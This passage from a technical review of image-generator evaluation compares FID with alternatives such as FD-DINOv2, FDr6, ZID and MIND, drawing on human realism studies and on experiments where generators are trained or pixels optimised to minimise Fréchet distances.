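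On ImageNet, FID's correlation with human judgements of realism has the wrong sign, but only because of one generator. Stein and colleagues deliberately included a version of the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 that makes realistic but repetitive images, and its FID is 17.24. Without it, the correlation is about −0.03, which suggests that FID was unrelated to realism on ImageNet rather than that it favoured worse images. This is still a serious failure, because Inception-V3 was trained on ImageNet. Missing classes may explain why the network is insensitive to faces, but not the poor results on images from the 1,000 classes it was trained on.

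The other two values for FID are also fragile. For bedrooms, leaving out one of the eight generators, a consistency model, changes the correlation from about −0.13 to +0.31. The −0.61 for faces depends heavily on Efficient-VDVAE, whose FID is far higher than the others'. Without it, the correlation is about −0.24. Ristori and colleagues found FID's correlation statistically significant only on CIFAR10.

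KID doesn't fit a Gaussian, yet its results are almost the same as FID's on every dataset, so the Gaussian fit can't be the main reason FID's results differ from human judgements.

### Other networks

With DINOv2 in place of Inception-V3, the Fréchet distance agrees much better with human judgements on ImageNet and LSUN Bedroom. It ranks the eight bedroom generators as people do, except that two adjacent ones are swapped. On ImageNet, the correlation is still about −0.75 without the repetitive version of DiT-XL/2. Some errors remain, such as the nearly equal distances for StyleGAN-XL (215) and ADM (203), although people made far more mistakes with ADM.

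FD-DINOv2 is least convincing on faces. It gives StyleGAN2-ADA and Efficient-VDVAE the same score, although people misjudged 21.5% of StyleGAN2-ADA's images and 8.8% of Efficient-VDVAE's. FID's correlation with human judgements is slightly stronger here (−0.61 against −0.50), but with nine generators neither value is significant. Without Efficient-VDVAE, the published figures give correlations of about −0.33 for FD-DINOv2 and −0.24 for FID, so neither score is a good guide to the realism of these faces.

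Stein and colleagues tested seven further networks. These were their main findings:

- CLIP, in the large ViT-L/14 version, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, agreed with people far better than Inception-V3 did.
- DreamSim, a set of networks adjusted to match human judgements of similarity, also did well, except on ImageNet.
- SwAV did relatively poorly, although earlier researchers had recommended it as a replacement for Inception-V3.
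- ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had much the same weaknesses as Inception-V3.

Training a network without class labels is not enough to make it suitable. SwAV and SimCLRv2 were both trained without labels, and SimCLRv2's distance correlates with human judgements in the wrong direction on two of the four datasets.

On ImageNet, the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP correlated much more weakly with the human error rate than the larger versions did. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used that small version to check whether lowering FID had really improved their images, so their FD-CLIP results are a less reliable guide to quality than results from a larger version would have been.

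Some metrics still disagree with human judgements when a better network supplies the features. On CIFAR10, precision computed from DINOv2 features tends to be higher for generators that fooled fewer people. The normalising flow had the lowest human error rate (8.8%) but a precision of 0.87, while PFGM++, a diffusion model, had an error rate of 43.6% and a precision of 0.75. Stein and colleagues conclude that precision probably measures more than realism. Unusual real images may contribute, since their nearest neighbours are far away and the large spheres around them can include poor generated images.

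Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 after comparing nine networks on these 41 generators. The top-scoring network in such a comparison usually looks somewhat better than it would on new data. DINOv2's large lead on bedrooms is unlikely to be luck, but the exact correlations may not hold for other generators.

### Diversity and rarity

FID is meant to measure both realism and variety, whereas the real-or-fake task measures only realism. A generator that produces a thousand convincing but similar pictures should therefore get a poor FID. If the diffusion models had achieved their realism by giving up variety, the disagreement between FID and human judgements would not be an error.

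To check this, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of $n$ images, divides the table by $n$ and calculates its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

For a set of 100 images, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they are all completely dissimilar. The researchers computed the score separately for each ImageNet class, with 100 images per class, and averaged the results.

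The repetitive version of DiT-XL/2, guided DiT, has a real loss of variety. Guidance pushes a diffusion model towards typical examples of the requested class. Guided DiT used a guidance strength of 4, compared with 1.5 for the normal version.

| Images | Vendi score per class (DINOv2) | Human error rate | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training photographs | 15.93 | – | – | – |
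| DiT-XL/2 | 14.17 | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| Guided DiT | 5.61 | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99 |

Guided DiT fooled people more often, but its images within each class were much more alike. Both distances are rightly worse because of this similarity, so FID's disagreement with the human error rate is justified in this case.

On ImageNet, people mistook GigaGAN's images for real photographs less often than any diffusion model's. Its variety within each class was also further from that of the training photographs than most diffusion models' was. Yet its FID (4.16) was lower than that of LDM and all three versions of ADM. Trading variety for realism can't explain this, because GigaGAN was generally worse at both.

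This argument has two weaknesses. The comparison with GigaGAN measures variety in DINOv2's features, so it relies on the network that Stein and colleagues promote. Also, recall computed with the same features is lower for GigaGAN (0.77) than for the three versions of ADM (0.84 to 0.85), but about the same as for LDM (0.76), so the case against FID is stronger for ADM than for LDM.

Another reason FD-DINOv2 agrees with people is that it gives less weight to variety than FID does. Guided DiT ranks second of the 11 ImageNet generators on FD-DINOv2 but last on FID. FD-DINOv2 may penalise low variety too little for someone who needs varied images, such as a developer making training data.

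People might also mistake unusual pictures for fakes, which would count against generators that produce more of them. Stein and colleagues tested this with the 2,000 real photographs in each pool, each judged by about 13 people. They compared the share of people who called a photograph fake with its rarity score, which is high for photographs in sparse regions of the feature space. The correlations on ImageNet and FFHQ were negligible, between −0.034 and 0.008.

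For bedrooms, the correlation was weak, at about 0.1. It largely disappeared when the researchers removed the 6% of photographs that people most often called fake, some of which were computer-rendered scenes. On CIFAR10, a correlation of 0.216 remained with Inception's features but almost none with DINOv2's. The test can't assign a rarity score to a photograph outside all the spheres around the other real images, so it left out 7% to 30% of the photographs, probably including some of the most unusual.

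Generators could also fool people by copying their training photographs. Stein and colleagues found clear copies on CIFAR10 but no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying on the other three datasets.

### A result in favour of Inception-V3

Hwang, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Anomaly Score*, used the same human data and found a stronger correlation for FID (−0.71) than for FD-DINOv2 (−0.54). They calculated each correlation across 31 generators from three datasets combined (12 for CIFAR10, 10 for ImageNet and 9 for FFHQ). They left out guided DiT and all the bedroom generators, for which DINOv2 has its largest advantage.

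Combining datasets is a problem because human error rates and distances are not comparable between them. People misjudged about 39% of images in tests of the eight best CIFAR10 generators and 23% in tests of the ten ImageNet ones, probably in large part because defects are hard to see in CIFAR10's tiny images. The CIFAR10 group has a lower average FID (3.0 against 6.0) but a higher average FD-DINOv2 (256 against 199), so FID appears to agree with human judgements and FD-DINOv2 appears to disagree. Both patterns come from comparing different datasets, so they don't show which network better ranks generators of the same kind of image.

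The gap also depends on how the distances are calculated. With the distances published by Stein and colleagues, the same 31 generators give about −0.56 for FID and −0.52 for FD-DINOv2. Hwang and colleagues used 10,000 images per generator instead of 50,000, which may explain some of the difference.

They concede that FID performs poorly on ImageNet. Their result is a reason not to compare FD-DINOv2 values across datasets, but it isn't evidence that Inception-V3 is the better network. The FFHQ results are a better reason to doubt DINOv2, since it has no clear advantage there.

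### Which defects people noticed

Participants answered "fake" without marking a region or describing a defect, so a malformed eye, a waxy texture and an impossible bed frame all count the same. The correlations show that FID misses much of what people use to spot generated images, but not whether it misses misshapen objects more often than bad textures. They also don't show how serious a defect was, since a barely suspicious image and a grotesque one can both get the answer "fake".

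Ristori and colleagues tried to recover some of this information with software. For each generator, they trained a small network to separate its images from real ones, then mapped how much each pixel contributed to the decision. Each network mostly learned the marks of its own generator and often classified images from others as real. A score combining the networks' accuracy with the strength of the maps correlated significantly with the human error rate on all four datasets, with coefficients from −0.69 on ImageNet to −0.96 on bedrooms. On faces the correlation was −0.90, far better than that of FID or FD-DINOv2.

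A network can detect patterns that are invisible to a viewer, so the maps are not a record of what people saw. The researchers also compared ways of summarising the maps on the same human data and preferred the one that worked best, which means the correlations may be somewhat inflated.

### Preferences for newer generators

The 41 generators date from 2023 or earlier. In studies of text-to-image models, people usually choose the image they prefer instead of judging which is real, and their preference depends on beauty and on how well an image fits its prompt.

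Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to the Stable Diffusion models, is an early case of this kind. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose their favourite among images from four systems. SDXL with an extra refinement stage won 48.4% of the choices, plain SDXL 36.9%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.9% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 6.7%. Yet SDXL had a worse FID than either earlier model on 10,000 image–caption pairs from COCO.

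This reversal is large, but its cause is unclear. People may have preferred SDXL's polished style, which is further from COCO's everyday photographs, in which case the problem would be the reference set. SDXL also makes images about 1024 pixels wide, so reducing them to 299 pixels discards much of the fine detail that people could see. Podell and colleagues concluded that FID does not suit text-to-image models but is still reasonable on ImageNet, because Inception-V3 was trained on ImageNet. The human error rates that Stein and colleagues measured on ImageNet contradict the second conclusion.

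Using DINOv2 embeddings has not solved the problem for newer models. Koo and colleagues (2025) compared FD-DINOv2 with the same human rankings they used for FID and CMMD. On the HPDv2 benchmark, it matched FID. For the nine newer generators on COCO captions, they report that it ordered 36.1% of pairs correctly, against 41.7% for FID. The ranks in their table imply 27.8% for FD-DINOv2. People ranked FLUX.1 [dev] first, but it came fifth on FID and seventh on FD-DINOv2. Stable Diffusion 2.1 came first on both metrics, although people ranked it seventh.

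This test is less controlled than the real-or-fake experiments. The human ranking came from votes on a public website, where people judged different images from the ones Koo and colleagues scored. Koo and colleagues used only 1,000 captions, and the nine FIDs lie between 10.14 and 11.68, so part of the order may be due to chance. As with SDXL, the reference images were COCO photographs, and the pictures people like best may not resemble those. Still, the result shows that FD-DINOv2's success on bedrooms can't be assumed to carry over to text-to-image models.

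A good FID on ImageNet is no substitute for such tests. *DiffusionBench* (2026) compared recent methods' ImageNet FID with their performance when trained to generate images from text, and found no strong correlation on any of three text-to-image benchmarks. Those benchmarks use automatic scores, so this is indirect evidence about what people would see. A 2026 preference study of generators trained directly on Fréchet distances provides more direct evidence.

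Some researchers now report several distances side by side. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FD-DINOv2 and CMMD as well as FID and KID, because Inception features can be inconsistent with human judgement. One of the generators it tests, SeFi-Image, works in a space built from DINOv2 features, so FD-DINOv2 is not an independent check on it. The new sampling method has the lowest FD-DINOv2 in all nine comparisons. It also has the lowest CMMD in all but one, SeFi-Image on COCO, where it scores 0.602 and two other methods score 0.559 and 0.579.

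## Generators trained to minimise FID

One way to find defects that FID misses is to train a generator to minimise FID and then look at its images. FID can't fall below zero, so if a generator reaches 0.7, repairing all the remaining defects could lower its score by at most 0.7. Any obvious defects still in its images therefore raise its FID very little. This limit applies only to that generator, because a defect's effect on FID depends on the errors already present.

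Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by selecting from already generated images, without altering them. Training a generator to minimise FID changes the images it produces, so it can also remove defects, provided that they raise FID.

The network used to compute FID should then influence which defects remain. In the workshop paper *Internalized Biases in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Jung and Keuper (2021) examined how reliably FID ranks GANs and found that it does not align with human perception. Replacing Inception-V3 with other image classifiers only biased the ranking in different ways. If they are right, a generator trained to minimise FID with any one classifier should keep the defects that this classifier misses.

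Training on FID itself was difficult at the time. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) added FID to the training objective of GANs and improved their FID, but such methods estimated the distance from one small batch of images at a time. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a way around this limit. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN in 2023.)

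### How FD-loss works

At each training step, a generator produces a batch of images, and the training program calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would affect the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A batch usually contains at most about 1,000 images, while a reliable FID needs about 50,000. Doing this calculation for 50,000 images at every step would take too much computing power for most researchers.

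FD-loss, a method by Yang and colleagues, estimates the Fréchet distance from many images but calculates gradients from only one batch. One version keeps a queue of features from, for example, the last 50,000 generated images. Each step adds the features of 1,024 new images, drops the oldest 1,024 and computes the distance from the whole queue. The method treats the stored features as constants, so the gradients pass only through the new images.

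The other version stores no individual features. It keeps a running average $\mu_g$ of the features and a running average $M_g$ of the products of every pair of features, and updates both after each batch:

$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta\,\mu_g + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_g \leftarrow \beta\,M_g + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}$$

The covariance is then $\Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^{\top}$. With $\beta = 0.999$, a new batch makes up 0.1% of each average, and its weight halves after about 690 more steps.

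Yang and colleagues tested both versions on pMF-B, a small generator that makes an ImageNet image in a single pass through its network. Its FID was 3.31 before the extra training, and estimating the distance from each batch alone raised it to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89, and the running averages lowered it to 0.81.

During this training, the generator learns about realism only from the mean and covariance of the training photographs' features, the same two statistics that FID uses. The researchers compute both once in advance and do not give the generator the photographs themselves.

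### A score from six networks

To judge the results with more than Inception-V3, Yang and colleagues needed to combine Fréchet distances from several networks, whose scales differ enormously. Between ImageNet's validation and training photographs, for example, the distance is 1.68 with Inception-V3, 56.87 with ConvNeXt and 0.04 with MAE. They therefore divided each generator's distance by the distance of the validation photographs. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of generated images, $\mathcal{T}$ the training photographs and $\mathcal{V}$ the validation photographs, the ratio for a network $\phi$ is

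$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi}(\mathcal{G}) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\mathcal{G},\mathcal{T})}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\mathcal{V},\mathcal{T})}$$

and FDr6 is the average over six networks:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^{6}(\mathcal{G}) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(\mathcal{G})$$

The six encoders used in FDr6 are Inception-V3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images and their captions. Lower FDr6 is better, and validation photographs have a value of exactly 1 by definition.

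A ratio of 2 means that the generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training photographs in the embedding as the validation photographs are, because the Fréchet distance formula gives a squared distance. Yang and colleagues overstate the difference when they interpret this ratio as meaning perceptually twice as far. They also did not test whether distances in these embeddings are proportional to the differences people see.

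The six networks also have very unequal influence on the average. For pMF-B before the extra training, the ratios are 1.98 for Inception-V3, 1.93 for ConvNeXt, 10.13 for DINOv2, 13.81 for MAE, 23.30 for CLIP and 31.03 for SigLIP. Their average, FDr6, is 13.70. SigLIP accounts for 38% of the sum of the ratios and Inception-V3 for only 2%. Reducing the generator's FID to zero would lower its FDr6 by only 0.33 if the other ratios stayed the same.

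### Training on different networks

FD-loss works with any network's features, so Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B using features from different networks and compared the results. None of the copies in the table used CLIP features in training, which makes the CLIP ratio a partly independent check.

| Network used in training | FID | FDr6 | CLIP ratio | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
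| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 | 254.6 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 | 294.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 | 281.0 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 | 347.1 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 | 344.0 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 | 399.4 |
| SigLIP and Inception-V3 | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 | 307.5 |
| SigLIP, Inception-V3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 | 307.8 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 232.2 |

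Training on Inception-V3 produced the lowest FID but improved FDr6 only modestly. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID but cut FDr6 by more than half. Yang and colleagues show sample images and judge that the Inception-trained copy looks better than the original pMF-B, but that the copies trained on newer networks have better object structure despite their much higher FIDs.

FDr6 is a biased measure for comparing these copies, because training on a network directly lowers that network's ratio. The SigLIP ratio fell from 31.03 to 3.61 in the SigLIP-trained copy, which accounts for 58% of that copy's improvement in FDr6. A fairer comparison leaves out both Inception-V3 and SigLIP. Over the remaining four networks, the average ratio is 12.29 for the original, 9.59 after training on Inception-V3 and 6.72 after training on SigLIP. The SigLIP-trained copy has the lower ratio on DINOv2 and CLIP,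 but the Inception-trained copy has the lower ratio on ConvNeXt and MAE. Most of the difference between the two copies' averages comes from CLIP, whose training resembles SigLIP's.

The case for MAE over Inception-V3 is somewhat stronger. The MAE-trained copy scores better than the Inception-trained one on three of the four networks that neither copy trained on (DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP) and worse on the fourth, ConvNeXt.

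Some of the high FIDs may also be justified. The SigLIP-trained copy has an Inception Score of 399.4, far above the 232.2 of real photographs, so Inception-V3 classifies its images with unusual confidence. That would happen if the copy produced more typical examples of each class and fewer odd ones. Its high FID would then correctly reflect the lost variety, as it did for the repetitive version of DiT-XL/2.

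A generator can achieve both a low FID and a low FDr6. Training on SigLIP and Inception-V3 together gave an FID of 0.89 and an FDr6 of 5.95, each close to the best result from a single network.

### JiT-H in a single pass

The clearest disagreement between FID and scores from the other networks comes from JiT, a family of diffusion models that normally need 50 steps, or up to 200 passes through the network, to make an image. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to train these models to produce a finished image in a single pass. Before this training, JiT-L, the middle size, had a one-pass FID of 291.59. Training on Inception-V3 alone lowered this to 0.77 and produced recognisable images. Inception-V3's features must therefore contain a great deal of information about what photographs look like, since the generator learned this much from only their mean and covariance.

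The finished images still scored poorly when evaluated with other networks. The table gives the results for JiT-H, the largest size. Every row after the first shows a ratio to the value for real validation photographs.

| Measure | Original, up to 200 passes | One pass, trained on Inception-V3 | One pass, trained on SigLIP, Inception-V3 and MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Inception-V3 | 1.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
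| ConvNeXt | 2.52 | 1.92 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2 | 4.28 | 5.39 | 2.10 |
| MAE | 5.65 | 13.21 | 0.43 |
| SigLIP | 11.91 | 20.70 | 1.68 |
| CLIP | 20.40 | 19.44 | 10.37 |
| FDr6 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |

The Inception-trained version has a much better FID than the original but a worse FDr6. The same happened with the two smaller sizes of JiT. With pMF and iMF, another family of single-pass generators, training on Inception-V3 improved both FID and FDr6 at all three sizes of each. The problem seems to arise when a generator has to learn single-pass generation from Inception-V3 alone, not when it refines images that are already good.

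The two single-pass versions of JiT-H make a more informative comparison because they share a starting point and differ only in the networks used for training. Their FIDs are almost the same, 0.72 and 0.75. Neither version was trained on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 or CLIP, but the three-network version's ratio with each of these is only 39% to 53% of the Inception-trained version's. A difference that appears consistently across three independent networks therefore barely affects FID. It is less certain that people would see the difference too, although Yang and colleagues note that JiT models trained on Inception-V3 alone may show artefacts.

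### Better FIDs than real photographs

ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, and many generators now score lower, including some that weren't trained on FID. When Yang and colleagues rescored published models, the token-based generator BAR-L had an FID of 1.01 and the diffusion model RAE-XL had 1.16. Yet people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that FID is no longer a useful signal of quality at scores this low.

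A generator trained to minimise FID can score better than real validation photographs because FID measures only how closely the statistics of the images' embeddings match those of the training photographs. The validation photographs are a separate sample, not adjusted to match those statistics. Part of their FID comes from the limited number of images. Vashist and colleagues found that even 50,000 photographs drawn at random from the training set had an FID of 0.85, so about half of the validation photographs' 1.68 is probably due to sampling.

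FD-loss brought three generators to an FID of 0.72, which is lower than the FID of a random sample of training photographs. The two measurements may have used different copies of Inception-V3, so a gap this small means little. Still, a generator's images can't be more like the training photographs than a random sample of those photographs is, in any sense that a viewer would care about.

Training on other networks can also bring their ratios below the 1.00 of real photographs. The largest pMF model, trained on MAE together with SigLIP and Inception-V3, had an MAE ratio of 0.35, and the copy of pMF-B trained on ConvNeXt had a ConvNeXt ratio of 0.34. A ratio below 1 in a network used for training is therefore weak evidence about that network's blind spots. Inception-V3 differs in that many generators have fallen below 1 without training on it directly. Years of choosing designs and settings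 by their FID may have had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compare this process to the whole field performing gradient descent on one metric.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare images, and collected 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, a participant saw two sheets of nine images from the same ImageNet class, without being told where the images came from. The participant chose the sheet with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a win for each side. In some comparisons, the sheets came from the same generator before and after FD-loss training, using the same starting noise. In others, one sheet came from a generator and the other contained real validation photographs.

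In all three families (pMF, iMF and JiT), people preferred the generator trained with FD-loss to the original. Against real photographs, the trained pMF-H did best of the generators in the study, but people still chose the photographs more often.

FID ranks the trained pMF-H (0.77) ahead of photographs (1.68), but people ranked it behind them in a vote, which is good evidence that FID misranks images at this level. FDr6 agrees with the vote, giving pMF-H 1.89 and the photographs 1.00. However, the photographs' score is fixed at 1.00, so any generator that scored higher would have ranked behind them.

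The votes on trained and original generators do not help to choose between FID and FDr6. All the trained generators in the vote were trained with SigLIP, Inception-V3 and MAE together, which improved both scores, so both predicted the result. Nobody voted on a generator trained with Inception-V3 alone, so the claim that the generator with the lowest FID does not make the best-looking images rests on the sample images and FDr6. The claim may well be true, but a vote between the two single-pass versions of JiT-H would have tested it directly.

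### Bad images with good FIDs

Yang and colleagues produced obviously bad images with a good FID when they trained pMF-B to improve both its Inception Score and its FID, using steps 100 times larger than usual. Its Inception Score rose to 660 and its FID fell from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had clear artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66. Other early runs had FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and equally poor images. Training for a high Inception Score may have caused the artefacts, but FID still improved despite them.

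Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, isolated the effect of FID more cleanly. They left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single pattern of noise to add to its images, solely to lower FID. The noise is clearly visible, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. The underlying images didn't change, so a better mix of contents or more variety can't explain the improvement. Presumably the noise moved the average features of pMF-B's images towards those of real images, as random tokens seem to have done in the experiment by Jayasumana and colleagues.

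Gao and colleagues call the general problem Fréchet hacking, in which the distance used for training keeps improving but the images, or their scores under other networks, do not. They also observed it in ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of training JiT-B on Inception-V3, the model's Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Their images from a JiT-L model trained on three networks still contain visible artefacts, so adding networks reduces the problem without removing it.

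One remedy is to add a second network that trains alongside the generator. It starts as a copy of Inception-V3 and trains to increase the distance between real and generated images, while the generator trains to reduce it, much as in a GAN. The network could increase the distance just by multiplying all its features by a constant $c$, which multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$ without detecting any new difference between the images. To prevent this, the method rescales the features so that the real images always have roughly the same spread in every direction.

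With this addition, the FID of JiT-B fell from 1.00 to 0.79, and its average ratio over three networks not used in training fell from 8.45 to 6.03. When Gao and colleagues froze the extra copy of Inception-V3, the two scores were 1.62 and 8.71, both worse than without the extra copy. A copy initialised from Inception-V3 also worked better than one initialised from SigLIP or MAE. These results suggest that the fixed weights of Inception-V3, more than its design, limit which defects it detects. No people rated the images, so the evidence again consists of other networks' scores and selected samples.

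### FDr6 with other networks

If a generator is trained on three of the six networks in FDr6, its FDr6 score partly measures how well that training worked. Gao and colleagues therefore also report FD-r3, an average over only the other three networks, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The table compares the two averages for some of the best generators. The first two generators listed were trained on SigLIP, Inception-V3 and MAE.

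| Generator | FID | FDr6 | FD-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H with FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| JiT-H with FD-loss | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 | 3.33 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 | 3.92 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 | 3.35 |

JiT-H drops from second place on FDr6 to last on FD-r3. The pMF-H model stays first, so its advantage extends beyond the networks used to train it. FD-r3 may not be neutral either, because REPA-E and RAE-XL also used pre-trained image networks in training.

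*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces single-pass generators called Priming Models. The paper leaves FD-loss's FID of 0.72 out of its comparison because that generator optimised the Fréchet distance directly. It also drops ConvNeXt from FDr6, because Priming Models use it in training, and averages the other five ratios.

One of their experiments shows how much this average depends on the networks used in training. They finished training the same generator with two different sets of networks. Using ConvNeXt and a ResNet-based variant of MAE gave an FID of 1.38 and a five-network average of 11.23. Using SigLIP, MAE and Inception-V3 gave a worse FID of 1.65 but a lower average of 6.13. Because the second set included three of the five networks in the average, Park and colleagues do not treat the lower average as independent evidence of better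 images.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FDr6 depends on the choice of networks and still fits a Gaussian to each set of features. They suspect that some defects go undetected by every network they tried. They recommend FDr6 as a more robust automatic score than FID, not as a substitute for human judgement.

### Images optimised pixel by pixel

A generator's design limits the images it can make, which may prevent it from exploiting every weakness of FID. Experimenters can avoid these limits by adjusting pixels directly. In 2022, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues showed in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* that changing pixels can produce a set of images with very good scores but low perceptual quality.

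In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of 512 noise images, each 64×64 pixels, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. Inception-V3 stayed fixed. The resulting images still look like noise, and no object is recognisable. Yet their FID was 24.7, while a separate set of real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference set. When Chen repeated the test with CIFAR-10, the optimised images scored 31.1 and the real ones 76.0.

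The optimised images had an unfair advantage because Chen used the same photographs to fit and score them. With only 512 images, a set's mean and covariance include a lot of chance variation, which the optimisation could reproduce but a separate set of photographs would not share. The optimisation had enough freedom to do this because the 512 images contain about 6.3 million adjustable pixel values, while the reference statistics contain about 2.1 million distinct numbers. The small sets also explain why all these FIDs are so high. The test shows that images can match the mean and covariance of Inception features without looking like anything, but not that FID would score noise better than photographs in ordinary use.

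KID also failed to separate the optimised images from real photographs, although Chen did not optimise for it. Its estimates were practically zero for both the photographs (0.0000086) and the optimised images (−0.000052). An unbiased estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

Chen's proposed alternative, ZID, uses the same Inception features but did separate the two sets. It measures how similar the images are within the real set and within the generated set. It uses three measures of similarity, summarises each in two ways, and combines the six results so that one large deviation is enough to raise the score. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to estimate how large a score chance alone would produce. The separate photographs scored 0.86, which is unremarkable. The optimised images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffled versions.

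The features of the noise images therefore differed from those of photographs in ways that FID and KID could not detect, but a different statistic revealed the difference without a new network. By contrast, the blurred eyes in Kabra and Balakrishnan's portraits barely changed the distance in Inception-V3's features.

ZID can also show whether a generated set varies too much or too little. FID can't, because swapping the real and generated sets leaves it unchanged. For images from DiT-XL/2, ZID showed too much variation without guidance and too little at guidance strengths of 2, 4 and 8. For the noise images, it didn't show whether variation was too high or too low, because two of its similarity measures gave conflicting results.

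A high ZID score means that two sets of features differ, not that the images look bad. Recognisable pictures from BigGAN, an older GAN, scored at least 328 in tests with 450 images, while the noise images scored 17.2. Chen warns that ZID scores are comparable only with the same number of images and the same reference set, so these figures don't prove that ZID would rank the noise ahead of BigGAN. But they give no reason to expect ZID to rank images by how realistic they look.

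## Whether the network, the Gaussian fit or the reference images is at fault

Researchers have blamed FID's failures on Inception-V3, on the Gaussian fit and on the real images in the reference set. Many experiments can't separate these explanations because they change more than one component at once. CMMD, for example, replaces both the network and the distance. Researchers have now also tested each of the three components by changing it and keeping the others fixed.

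### The Gaussian fit

The case against the Gaussian fit starts from the two-dimensional example in which four clouds of points drift apart. Jayasumana and colleagues began with a round Gaussian cloud whose variance is $\sigma^2$ in every direction. They compared it with four smaller clouds of equal weight, centred at a distance $\lambda$ to the left, to the right, above and below. Moving the centres outwards adds $\lambda^2/2$ to the variance in each direction, so they narrowed each small cloud to a variance of

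$$\tau^2 = \sigma^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

which keeps the overall mean and covariance the same. The Fréchet distance therefore stayed at 0.0, while the kernel distance rose to 244.9. When $\lambda$ reaches $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, the clouds have shrunk to four points. The correction for sample size in FID∞ made no difference, because the error does not come from having too few points.

Jayasumana and colleagues applied three statistical tests to the embeddings of 30,000 COCO photographs to find out whether real features also depart from a Gaussian. The tests measure asymmetry, tail heaviness and overall distance from a normal distribution. All three rejected normality for Inception-V3, with p-values of practically zero. The researchers had expected this because features that separate 1,000 classes should form clusters. CLIP embeddings also failed the tests, so FD-CLIP rests on the same false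 assumption as FID.

The test for heavy tails put the Inception features 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected of a Gaussian, a number that is large mainly because there are so many images and features. Solving the test's formula for kurtosis (the measure of heavy tails), with 30,000 images and 2,048 features, gives a value only about 15% above that of a Gaussian. The features are certainly not Gaussian, but the test doesn't measure how often a Gaussian fit ranks two generators in the wrong order.

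The Gaussian fit can only make the distance between two sets of features too small. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) notes in a proof that the Fréchet distance between the two fitted Gaussians never exceeds the true distance between the sets. Apart from sampling error, a nonzero FID therefore reflects a real difference in the features. FID can still rank two generators wrongly if the fit understates one generator's distance from the reference images more than the other's.

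The direct test is to keep the Inception features and drop the Gaussian fit. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, did this with a sliced Wasserstein distance. Their method draws a random direction $u$ in the feature space and projects every embedding onto it, which leaves one number per image. It then sorts the $n$ real and the $n$ generated numbers, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. The score repeats this for $M$ directions:

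$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\top}X)_j - \mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\top}Y)_j\right|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the factor $3d$ only scales the values to be close to those of FID. With unlimited data and directions, MIND is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would be above zero for the four drifting clouds.

During the training of a diffusion model on 64-pixel ImageNet images, MIND on 5,000 images correlated highly with FID on 50,000, so removing the Gaussian fit changed little in an ordinary training run. Without the Gaussian fit, fewer images were needed to distinguish generated images from real ones. 5,000 of each were enough for MIND, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better than FID at ranking slightly blurred photographs by their amount of blur.

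The agreement within a single training run is weak evidence on its own. The KID results are better evidence because KID was wrong in the same way as FID on the unfinished Muse images and had nearly the same correlations with human judgement across the 41 generators. For ordinary generators, the Gaussian fit therefore looks like a minor cause. It matters more when training pushes the mean and covariance directly towards the reference values, as FD-loss does.

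### More sampling steps, better images, worse FID

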